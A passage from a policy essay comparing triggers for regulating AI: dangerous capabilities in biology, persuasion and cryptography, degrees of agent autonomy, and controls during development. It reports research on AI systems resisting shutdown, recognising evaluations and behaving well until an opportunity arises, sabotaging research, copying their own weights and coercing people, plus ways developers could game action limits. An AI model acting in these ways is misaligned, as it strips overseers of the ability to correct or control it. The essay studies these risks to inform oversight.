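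In May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order required agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes pathogens more harmful, until a stricter policy was ready. The White House science office had 120 days to write one and missed the deadline. In August 2026, Pappas's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* still described research on AI-designed biology as outpacing regulation.

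The pathogen rules show that controls at the research stage can be selective. They apply only to particular biological agents and results, so most biology research is unaffected. A similar rule for AI might cover models trained to predict how dangerous a virus is but exempt models that predict the weather.

But the comparison fails in one important respect, because pathogens spread by themselves. A virus that escapes from a laboratory can start an epidemic even if everyone involved meant well, and sealed laboratories and prior review exist largely to prevent that. If the weights of a design program without autonomy leak, a person still has to make each further copy and carry out each harmful use. Only the part of pathogen oversight that guards against misuse therefore applies to such a program. Reviewers of a pathogen experiment also know which organism is involved, while those who review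 a general model before training may have little idea what it will be able to do.

### Designing molecules and genomes

The most widely cited demonstration of a dangerous capability in a system without autonomy comes from *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used a program that proposes new medicines and normally avoids toxic ones. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats, they set it to look for toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the program predicted to be at least as deadly.

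The researchers made none of these molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones is only a prediction, and some may be unstable or impossible to produce. Finding VX shows that the predictions are informative, but its structure has been public for decades, so finding it again made nobody more capable of causing harm. The new molecules would be useful only to someone able to make and test them, and far fewer people can do that than can run the software.

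The experiment also shows why banning the capability itself would hinder drug development. Chemists predict toxicity to keep poisonous compounds out of medicines, and the program needed the same capability to find poisons. A control would therefore have to limit who can use the program or what they can ask it to do.

The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, tried to remove part of the capability by excluding the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. They imposed this research-stage control on themselves, but they also published the weights, so other people can train the model further on the excluded genomes.

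*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) sets out a test of the exclusion, which trains a version of Evo 2 on the missing kind of virus and checks whether the model gets better at modelling viral sequences, predicting the effects of mutations and predicting virulence. For the last two, the test also examines the model's internal layers for relevant information that does not appear in its output. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, with sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The retrained model became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen, but it was only slightly better than chance at recognising mutations that help a virus escape immunity.

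Excluding virus data from a model's training is still useful even if someone can partly undo it. The exclusion stops casual users and has few drawbacks, although honest virologists lose a tool. Reversing it takes suitable data, computing power and experience in training models, and people who have all three probably need the model's help least. The exclusion would be much harder to undo if the developers kept the model's weights on their own servers.

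Researchers have already turned some genome designs into working viruses. Samuel King and colleagues reported in *Science* (2026) that they had used a genome model to design new bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger eukaryote disputes how new they are, comparing the work to training a language model on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, and then asking it for a long poem about a man who kills an albatross. Eukaryote nevertheless urges scientists to stop this line of research while the results are still modest.

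Specialised programs like these are difficult to use, which limits who can benefit from them. General chatbots may make them easier to use. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents built on language models can carry out the first steps of working with biological design tools. It recommends testing whether such agents can also produce designs. If they can, a regulator that assesses the design program alone will underestimate how many people can use it.

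### Novices with and without a chatbot

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. This score measures the model's knowledge. To measure uplift, researchers have to compare people given the model with people who do not have it.

Chatbots greatly improve novices' performance on biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who had chatbots with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks relevant to biological security. The chatbot users were 4.16 times as accurate, and on three of the four sets with an expert benchmark they beat experts who had only the internet. The absolute gain is less dramatic, since a commentary called *Novice Uplift?* gives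 the scores as roughly 5% without chatbots and 17% with them. The chatbots often scored higher working alone than the novices did using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of them. Nearly nine in ten participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

In a laboratory, the effect was much harder to find. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind, run in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to teach themselves tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have the internet and the leading chatbots, without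 the usual safety filters, and 76 to have the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a chatbot.

| Outcome | Chatbots and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

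Only four chatbot users and five others completed the core sequence, which was the main outcome, and that difference is well within chance. Of the cell culture results, only the one for regular attenders is statistically significant. Chatbot users got further on average. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

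This null result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial gives good reason to doubt a tenfold average effect, but chatbots could have more than doubled success or slightly reduced it.

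It also does not show that a lack of hands-on skill was what held people back. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, in which participants had to choose DNA fragments and then join them. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 chatbot users who requested materials as choosing correctly. But many of them had requested both right and wrong fragments, and 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Four more used the wrong method. The other 29 had a workable plan, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

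If all 60 had begun with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who plan badly may also be less skilled at lab work. Still, much of the failure was in planning, where chatbots should be most useful and where they often gave bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. A trial of mid-2025 chatbots is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do at the end of 2026, and the paper reporting it warns against treating it as a worst case.

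### Materials, equipment and practical skill

The main objection to capability controls is that a capability does not cause harm by itself. As Kapoor and Narayanan say of bioattacks, an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical know-how. Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for the know-how that people gain through lab work.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. Manual techniques, such as measuring small volumes of liquid, take days to learn with a supervisor or weeks without one. Learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the easier skills, which thousands of school and university students acquire each year.

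The laboratory trial partly supports each side. More than half of the novices who had only the internet learned to keep cells alive within eight weeks, a task the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core sequence, even though the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials. An attacker would have to obtain both without attracting attention, and would also have to combine the steps into one project, which the trial did not require. The practical barriers for novices were therefore still substantial in 2025. The trial is much weaker evidence about a trained biologist who already has a laboratory but lacks one piece of specialist knowledge.

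Automation may also weaken the barrier. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a Chinese system in which AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and run the instruments. Its users need less practical skill than they would at an ordinary bench. However, people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and fixed some of its breakdowns, and the demonstrations used only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. Turner concludes that the work does not show that novices can do anything dangerous.

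The objection therefore refutes the claim that a dangerous output is as bad as a dangerous act. But the output can still add risk, because removing one of three obstacles can make an attack more likely. The objection is most useful for deciding where to place a control. While materials are the scarce ingredient, a dollar spent guarding them will probably prevent more harm than a dollar spent restricting chatbots.

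### Marginal risk

The amount a system adds is its marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made the idea central to the debate about open-weight models. They ask how much a model increases the risk beyond what people can already do with existing technology, such as a search engine, and how well existing defences would cope with the increase. In symbols, if P₁ is the chance of harm with the system, P₀ the chance without it, and h the size of the harm,

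marginal risk = (P₁ − P₀) × h

Hong and colleagues gave the comparison group internet access so that they could estimate how much a chatbot adds beyond it. Comparing chatbot users with people who had no help would have measured the value of having any information at all.

An invented example shows how much the uncertainty can matter. Suppose that the chance of a biological attack is 1% a year without chatbots, that the attack would cost $10 billion, and that chatbots multiply its likelihood by the same factor as they multiplied success in the trial. This last assumption gives the trial result a lot of weight, since a successful attack takes much more than success at a laboratory task. Suppose also that a control costs $20 million a year and removes half of the risk that chatbots add.

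| Multiplier | Marginal risk per year | Net gain from the control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (low end) | None: the chatbot reduces risk | A loss of at least $20 million |
| 1.42 (central estimate) | $42 million | $1 million |
| 2.62 (high end) | $162 million | $61 million |

The trial's result is therefore compatible both with a control that wastes money and with one whose benefits are worth four times its cost. Reporting only "no significant uplift" would hide this.

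The choice of baseline can matter as much as the measurement. The comparison group in the laboratory trial could not use any AI, so the trial measured what chatbots as a whole contribute. A developer about to release a new model will prefer to compare it with the models already available, and by that standard almost any release looks harmless. But ten releases that each raise the risk by 10% together multiply it by about 2.6. A regulator needs the comparison with existing models to judge what holding back a particular release would achieve, and the comparison with a world without such models to judge how much defence society now needs.

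### Persuasion

Persuasion requires no laboratory, because the system's words are themselves the means of influence. The person whose judgment is supposed to check the output before it has an effect is also the target of the persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured the strength of this influence in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. AI moved opinion by 8.2 points more than the ordinary workers did,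 5.6 more than the tournament winners and 4.6 more than the debaters.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The debaters improved slightly, though possibly by chance, and still lost. When the researchers restricted the AI to messages about as long as a debater's, written at a debater's speed, it lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters.

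The likely reason is the amount of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted version. The total number of claims predicted persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a partner's claims were false.

The AI was also better than professional fundraisers at raising money. After talking to one or the other, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised donations by an average of 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. Most of the effects faded, however. Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on new donations was no longer detectable after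 about four and a half months.

These participants had agreed to a conversation and spent about a quarter of an hour on it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one and had 3,160 American voters use it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

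The covert campaign moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was detectable but only about a tenth the size of the open one. The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. Even after the researchers added a news story and suggested topics to encourage talk about economics, basic income never came up for 40% of the group.

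The two experiments are consistent, because total influence is the effect of a persuasive conversation multiplied by how often people have one. If the open conversation works equally well on everyone, a campaign that drew one voter in 20 into it would shift average opinion by about 1 point, as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion. The skill is well established, but access to people's attention is missing.

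Testing a model's persuasive skill before release would therefore reveal little about the danger to an election. Removing the skill would also be difficult, since most users want a model that can supply 37 relevant facts on request. Limits on the length and speed of messages in political campaigns look more promising, given the tie with the debaters, and so does testing models for accuracy. These are mostly rules about systems and uses. However, the experiment by Velez and colleagues points to one gap in a rule that punishes malicious users. In a covert campaign, the intent comes from the company that controls the chatbot, and the user has only asked a question.

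### When the finding is the hazard

In cryptography, the mathematics of keeping data secret and proving who sent it, a person may be able to use a dangerous result without materials or an audience. Anyone who obtains a method for breaking a code needs only a computer to use it, though some methods require a very large one.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding the attack, and the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16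 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so publishing the attack endangered no one and kept a weak design out of use.

Mythos Preview can do more than answer questions, and Anthropic had restricted its release because of its skill at hacking. But the danger of such a mathematical result does not come from the model's autonomy, since the same mathematics would be just as dangerous if a chatbot without tools had written it.

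Findings about codes already in use are more dangerous. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public and say that the newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, December 2026).

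A rule that applied only at release would have come too late, because both companies made these discoveries while testing unreleased models. A rule on use would punish anyone who exploited the weaknesses, but only after the method had reached them. The important decision was what to do with the result, so a suitable control would cover reporting and publication. Security researchers already keep a software flaw secret until the software's maker can fix it, and Anderljung and colleagues cite that practice as a model for handling dangerous AI capabilities.

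A general ban on publishing would be too broad. Five days before the joint statement, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers, and such a ban would have kept all four from defenders. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the US standards.

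Marginal risk here depends on how soon somebody else could make the same discovery. When an AI system finds a method that no human has found, an attacker who obtained it would get far more uplift than any measured in the biology trials. But two companies reached such results separately, so a third may too, and withholding a method probably delays others for only a limited time. The value of that delay depends on how much vulnerable cryptography people replace in the meantime. Anthropic and OpenAI have both brought forward their own move to the newer standards, to the first half of 2027.

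## The case for making autonomy the trigger

Some researchers would apply strict controls once AI systems act on their own, whereas a rule on dangerous capabilities treats a chatbot and an agent alike if they have the same skill. A person who has to approve or carry out each step can refuse, and a system that acts alone removes this safeguard. Supporters disagree about how much autonomy is too much and whether to respond with a ban, a limit or a different kind of AI.

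### Giving up control

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risk to people rises as users give up more control. Its four authors all worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI agents hacked the following year. Mitchell and colleagues grade autonomy by what the model decides within a program, while Feng and colleagues grade it by what is left for the user to do.

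| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which path the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including its inputs | What the program does |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, how and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
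| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including what new code to write and run | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to stop short of the last level of autonomy, at which an agent writes and runs new code. At the first four levels, developers control the code that the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code can open security holes that its developers did not foresee, and it may find a way around their safeguards. Mitchell and colleagues think semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

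They reached this conclusion by collecting statements about agents from research, product marketing, business surveys and news reports. They sorted these under 14 values, such as privacy and accuracy, and judged how increasing autonomy affects each one. For nine values they see mainly growing risk, and for the other five, including efficiency and equity, they see both risks and benefits. For seven of the 14, some of the risk comes from the underlying model and is present at every level of autonomy, even in a program that only prints text.

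These are judgments, since Mitchell and colleagues did not count incidents or run an experiment. But arithmetic supports their claim that errors build up over a chain of actions. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will complete 50 steps without error about 60% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. A person who checks the work between steps can stop an early mistake from spoiling the rest.

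In 1980, computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems. This is good evidence for requiring human checks before an irreversible act, which is a narrower claim than that autonomy should be the trigger for controls. The faulty computers only supplied information, so the episode is also evidence that a system can be dangerous without acting for itself.

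The scope of the proposed ban is unclear because the paper defines full autonomy in two ways. The table would classify any agent that writes and runs new code as fully autonomous, and coding agents do this every day. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", which would allow a coding agent to work inside a sandbox. The second definition is more practical, but the ban's effectiveness would then depend on how well the sandbox contains the agent.

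### When tests cannot show that an agent is safe

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose a ban on long-term planning agents that plan much further ahead, and much more effectively, than people can. They see particular risks in reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding it for results. If an advanced system's objective is to maximise its reward, and people may at some point withhold that reward, the system has a strong incentive to take people out of the loop.

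An invented example shows why the planning horizon matters. An agent earns one point a day, and its operators will switch it off after 10 days. If it cooperates, it earns 10 points. If it resists, it has a 5% chance of continuing to earn points and otherwise gets none. An agent that plans 20 days ahead expects only 1 point from resisting, so it does better by cooperating. Resisting becomes the better choice when the agent plans more than 200 days ahead, and at 1,000 days it expects 50 points from resisting. The agent can have this incentive without any hostility to people, even if the work that earns the points is harmless.

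Cohen and colleagues think tests are unlikely to uncover such a tendency, because a capable planner may recognise a test and behave well until it has a real opportunity. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley institute where Cohen was a research fellow, explains that a fully realistic test of whether a system would escape human control would give it the chance to do so. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that researchers have since found that some models can tell when they are being evaluated and adjust their behavior.

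Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. These controls would apply at the research stage.

It is hard to decide which agents are "sufficiently capable". If tests cannot settle the question, a regulator needs some other sign of danger, and Cohen and colleagues suggest only one specific sign, the computing power used in training. The rule might therefore cover large models that plan poorly and exclude small ones that plan well. It would also be hard to lift, since good behavior in a test would be weak evidence of safety. A developer would need other evidence, such as a reliable reading of a model's goals from its internal workings.

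The same reasoning supports lighter treatment of systems without autonomy. A molecule-design program has no long-term plan that a bad test result would frustrate, so it has no incentive to hide what it can do, though testers may still overlook a capability. Regulators can therefore give more weight to test results for such programs than for long-term planning agents.

### A system built to explain

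Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, wants developers to pursue intelligence without building agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it.

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three pillars. Affordances are the actions open to a system, goal-directedness is its tendency to favour some outcomes over others, and intelligence is its ability to acquire and use knowledge. They argue that a system needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one of them would prevent most escapes.

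Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and its only kind of action would be to state probabilities. Its world model would generate theories that could explain the available data. Its inference machine would combine these theories to estimate the probability of an answer, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data. If two theories are equally good and only one predicts that a drug will kill the patient, the system should put the chance of death at about one half. A system that relied on a single theory might report that the drug is safe.

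Scientist AI would also learn differently from a chatbot. Developers usually train chatbots to imitate human writing and then reward them for answers that people like. Bengio and colleagues fear that imitation passes on human drives such as self-preservation, and that the rewards encourage deception. Scientist AI would instead treat a sentence in its data as evidence that someone wrote it, and estimate separately whether the sentence is true.

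If this works, regulators could relax the controls that guard against systems deceiving their testers or resisting shutdown. They would still need controls on misuse. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could ask Scientist AI to help design a biological weapon, or turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. They propose using another copy of the system to block dangerous answers, but stress that technical measures will not be enough without laws and international treaties.

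Some systems without tools would not qualify for lighter treatment either. An ordinary chatbot has little access or initiative, but on this account its training may have given it goals that nobody specified. A regulator can check a system's permissions by inspecting the software around the model, but checking whether the model has goals is much harder.

Bengio and colleagues would also accept some agents that a rule based on autonomy alone would restrict. A self-driving car acts on its own, but its knowledge and possible actions may be so narrow that people can operate it safely. The same may be true of a robot that runs drug experiments. The danger they want to prevent comes from the combination of all three pillars.

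### LawZero's progress

Bengio started LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop Scientist AI. Its main result so far is the safety argument in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues. The paper requires that training reward the predictor only for how well it explains a fixed set of data, never for what happens after people use its answers. Separate software, which people can audit, would take any actions the wider system needs, and a guardrail would withhold answers that raised the risk of harm too much.

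The central theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly generated, untrained predictors are grouped by the size of their errors. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. For instance, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any group, and training makes dangerous ones up to 1,000 times as common, the probability is at most one in a million.

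The theorem is simple algebra, and whether it offers any reassurance depends on R and C. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such errors. These arguments are plausible but still need testing. The theorem also does not cover a single answer that does great harm, deliberate misuse, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. The paper specifies what the step that separates facts from people's claims must achieve, but gives no finished method for doing it.

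LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". It proposes experiments to test those assumptions and says LawZero is now researching agentic extensions. According to Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026), the organisation had about 40 staff and no settled product in July 2026. Its immediate goal was a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components.

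*AI Safety* (2026) gives Scientist AI a similar supervisory role. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, for example, Scientist AI would predict the consequences. The paper adds that the predictor would need independent verification and operational controls. It would then be part of an autonomous system, and a regulator would have to assess the whole system because a safe predictor could still be attached to a badly designed agent.

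### Limiting consecutive actions

If controls depend on autonomy, regulators need a way to measure it. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, proposes counting the actions an agent takes without human involvement. Osogami, who is concerned with human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe, would let an agent take T consecutive actions once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk.

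If experience has established this for sequences of 49 actions, an agent may take 50 and must then stop for a human check. Once there is enough evidence about sequences of 50, the limit rises to 51. Agents that cooperate share a single count, based on what Osogami calls an action graph. Two cooperating agents that take 30 actions each have therefore taken 60 and exceeded the limit, though neither would have alone. Either a central controller has to keep count or the agents have to report their actions to each other.

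The rule rests on two assumptions: that no single action can cause a catastrophe in normal circumstances, and that circumstances remain normal enough for one more action after a sequence that has proved very low in risk. Osogami would therefore require developers to exclude inherently dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon.

He would require developers or deployers to file three documents. The first describes the actions the agent may take on its own. The second gives the maximum number of consecutive actions and explains how the developer counts them, since it may make sense to count calls to other software but not each word of the agent's reasoning. The third provides evidence, such as test results and operating history, that shorter sequences are safe. A regulator would then decide whether to allow deployment.

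Many existing proposals rely on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Osogami accepts that this is a fairly good guide to the abilities of ordinary language models and would keep it as one part of regulation. But he considers the usual thresholds arbitrary, and new techniques can produce the same abilities with less computation. His main objection is that training compute doesn't measure the reasoning done after training, which is when agents do much of theirs, for instance by searching through many possible plans.

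A regulator could try to limit the computation that an agent uses while running. Osogami objects that copies of an agent can work in parallel, and that one run can reuse the results of another. An agent that keeps learning may also come to do in one quick step what once took a long search. He prefers to count actions, because they are easier to observe than the agent's reasoning or the state of the whole world.

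The evidence he asks for would be difficult to obtain for rare disasters. If an agent completes 10,000 independent sequences of 49 actions without a disaster, the true disaster rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 sequences, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion disaster-free sequences. Even that many would not rule out the agents that worry Cohen and colleagues, which might behave well throughout the trial and wait for a better opportunity.

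Osogami intends the rule to slow the growth of autonomy, and it could slow it drastically. If each additional action required a month of evidence, raising the limit from 50 to 1,000 actions would take 79 years. His framework lets governments choose how to measure the similarity between sequences, so they could allow larger steps. Raising the limit by 10% a month would reach 1,000 in less than three years, but each step would go further beyond what experience had shown to be safe.

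### Measuring agency inside the model

A count of actions records what an agent does, whereas Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want to measure how strongly a language model tends to act as an agent. They treat agency as separate from intelligence and give it three dimensions:

- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks, whatever each task requires.
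- Independent operation is how far it proceeds without human oversight, making reasonable assumptions instead of asking for clarification.
- Goal persistence is how steadily it pursues a goal despite obstacles, changing its strategy when the first attempt fails.

Their method uses probes, which are simple statistical tools that read a feature from the numbers inside a model. Earlier researchers had built probes for a model's estimate of its user's age, gender, education and social status, along with a dashboard for changing those estimates. Boddy and Joseph propose similar "agency sliders" for their three dimensions. If h is the model's internal state and v is the direction in that state that corresponds to persistence, the slider changes the state to

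h + αv

The software adjusts α until another probe shows the desired level of persistence.

Boddy and Joseph argue that these readings would be harder for a model to manipulate than its visible behavior. Regulators could use them to require pre-deployment tests, set different limits for different industries and impose a ceiling on all agents. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher readings. However, they proposed the method without testing it and write that it "requires empirical validation". Nobody yet knows whether the three dimensions correspond to directions that a probe can find, or whether moving a slider would change an agent's behavior over a long task.

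Another reason for caution is that a capable model might detect a slider and behave differently while someone is using it. Researchers at LawZero disturbed the internal activity of language models while the models processed a particular sentence, then asked them which sentence was affected. The models could identify it, often with perfect accuracy. The disturbances were random noise and masking, which are cruder than a slider.

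Choosing the settings would be difficult too. Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent in critical infrastructure might have low preference rigidity and independence but high goal persistence, for reliability. However, an attempt to switch the agent off is also an obstacle to its goal. A regulator would want the agent to persist when a pump breaks but stop when an operator tells it to, and a single persistence setting might not separate the two cases.

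### What a rule on autonomy misses

Developers could game a limit on actions because they decide what counts as one. They could put 1,000 commands into a script and count running it as a single action. Under a limit of 50 actions, an agent could also save its notes at the fiftieth and let a new copy continue. Osogami raises much the same problems, with parallel copies and stored results, against limits on computation, and he has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance. Careless supervision would also weaken the limit. If a person approved each further 50 actions without looking, 19 approvals would let the agent take 1,000.

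Osogami addresses overly broad actions by arguing that an agent is not ready for deployment if its developer cannot ensure that each action is safe. This rule would prevent the trick with the script, but if regulators applied it strictly, it would also rule out most coding agents, because a command to run any code can do almost anything the computer allows.

A short sequence of actions can also cause grave harm. Osogami recognises that the safety of an action depends on its context, and he claims only that longer sequences make more dangerous outcomes possible. But even an action as ordinary as sending a message could publish a method for breaking cryptography that people still rely on. An agent with administrator access could delete a hospital's records in a few steps. Limits on permissions would do more to prevent such harm than a limit of 50 actions.

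A dangerous design program with no autonomy escapes the rule entirely. The table applies three of the proposals to four hypothetical systems.

| System | Ban on full autonomy (Mitchell and colleagues) | Ban on capable long-term planners (Cohen and colleagues) | Limit on actions (Osogami) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that designs nerve agents | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Unattended agent that only does sums | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, if sums count as actions |
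| Coding agent in a sandbox | Depends on the definition | Covered only if it is a capable enough planner | Covered, if regulators allow it at all |
| Agent that plans years ahead better than people | Covered, if it writes and runs its own code | Covered | Covered |

The first two rows show opposite errors. None of the proposals applies to the program that designs nerve agents, even though it is dangerous. The agent that does sums is harmless, but its developer might have to submit three filings and stop it for regular checks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that treating very different agents alike can create both unnecessary barriers and dangerous gaps in oversight. Their own profiles avoid this by grading three other properties as well as autonomy.

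Supporters of an autonomy trigger can reply that they never meant it to cover every danger. Osogami writes about catastrophe caused by agents, and Bengio and colleagues call for separate legal measures against misuse. The gap is therefore decisive only against making autonomy the sole trigger. Autonomy is still useful for choosing between controls. Regular human checks make sense for an agent with wide permissions but would achieve nothing for a design program that already stops after every answer. A regulator would do better to restrict who can use the program and require its developer to protect it from theft.

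## The case for controls that begin during development

A rule on dangerous capabilities or on autonomy must still specify when it begins to apply. Many AI companies' safety policies focus on testing models before release. Some researchers think this is too late because a model can cause harm as soon as it exists.

### Three routes to harm before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) compares AI models with ordinary products. Carmakers crash-test cars and toymakers check for choking hazards before selling anything, because the main risk is to the customer. Testing AI models just before release makes sense if most of their risk also comes from customers' use, but a company can endanger people who aren't its customers just by owning a powerful model or using it internally.

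METR describes three ways a model could lead to harm before its release. Someone could steal its weights or the technical secrets needed to build a similar model. Employees could misuse it themselves. Or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended, either during training or while the company uses it. It might then sabotage research, copy its own weights out of the company's computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. Testing before release is too late if any of this has already happened, although METR still thinks such tests are necessary to stop outsiders from misusing a model.

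Only the pursuit of unintended goals requires autonomy. A molecule-design program cannot copy itself out of a laboratory, but a thief can copy it.

| Route to harm | Requires autonomy? | Example with a molecule-design program | Controls that address it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | No | A criminal group copies the program | Protecting the weights |
| Misuse by insiders | No | An employee uses it to look for poisons | Restricting and recording internal access |
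| Unintended goals | Yes | None: it stops after every answer | Monitoring and containing the system, or not building it |

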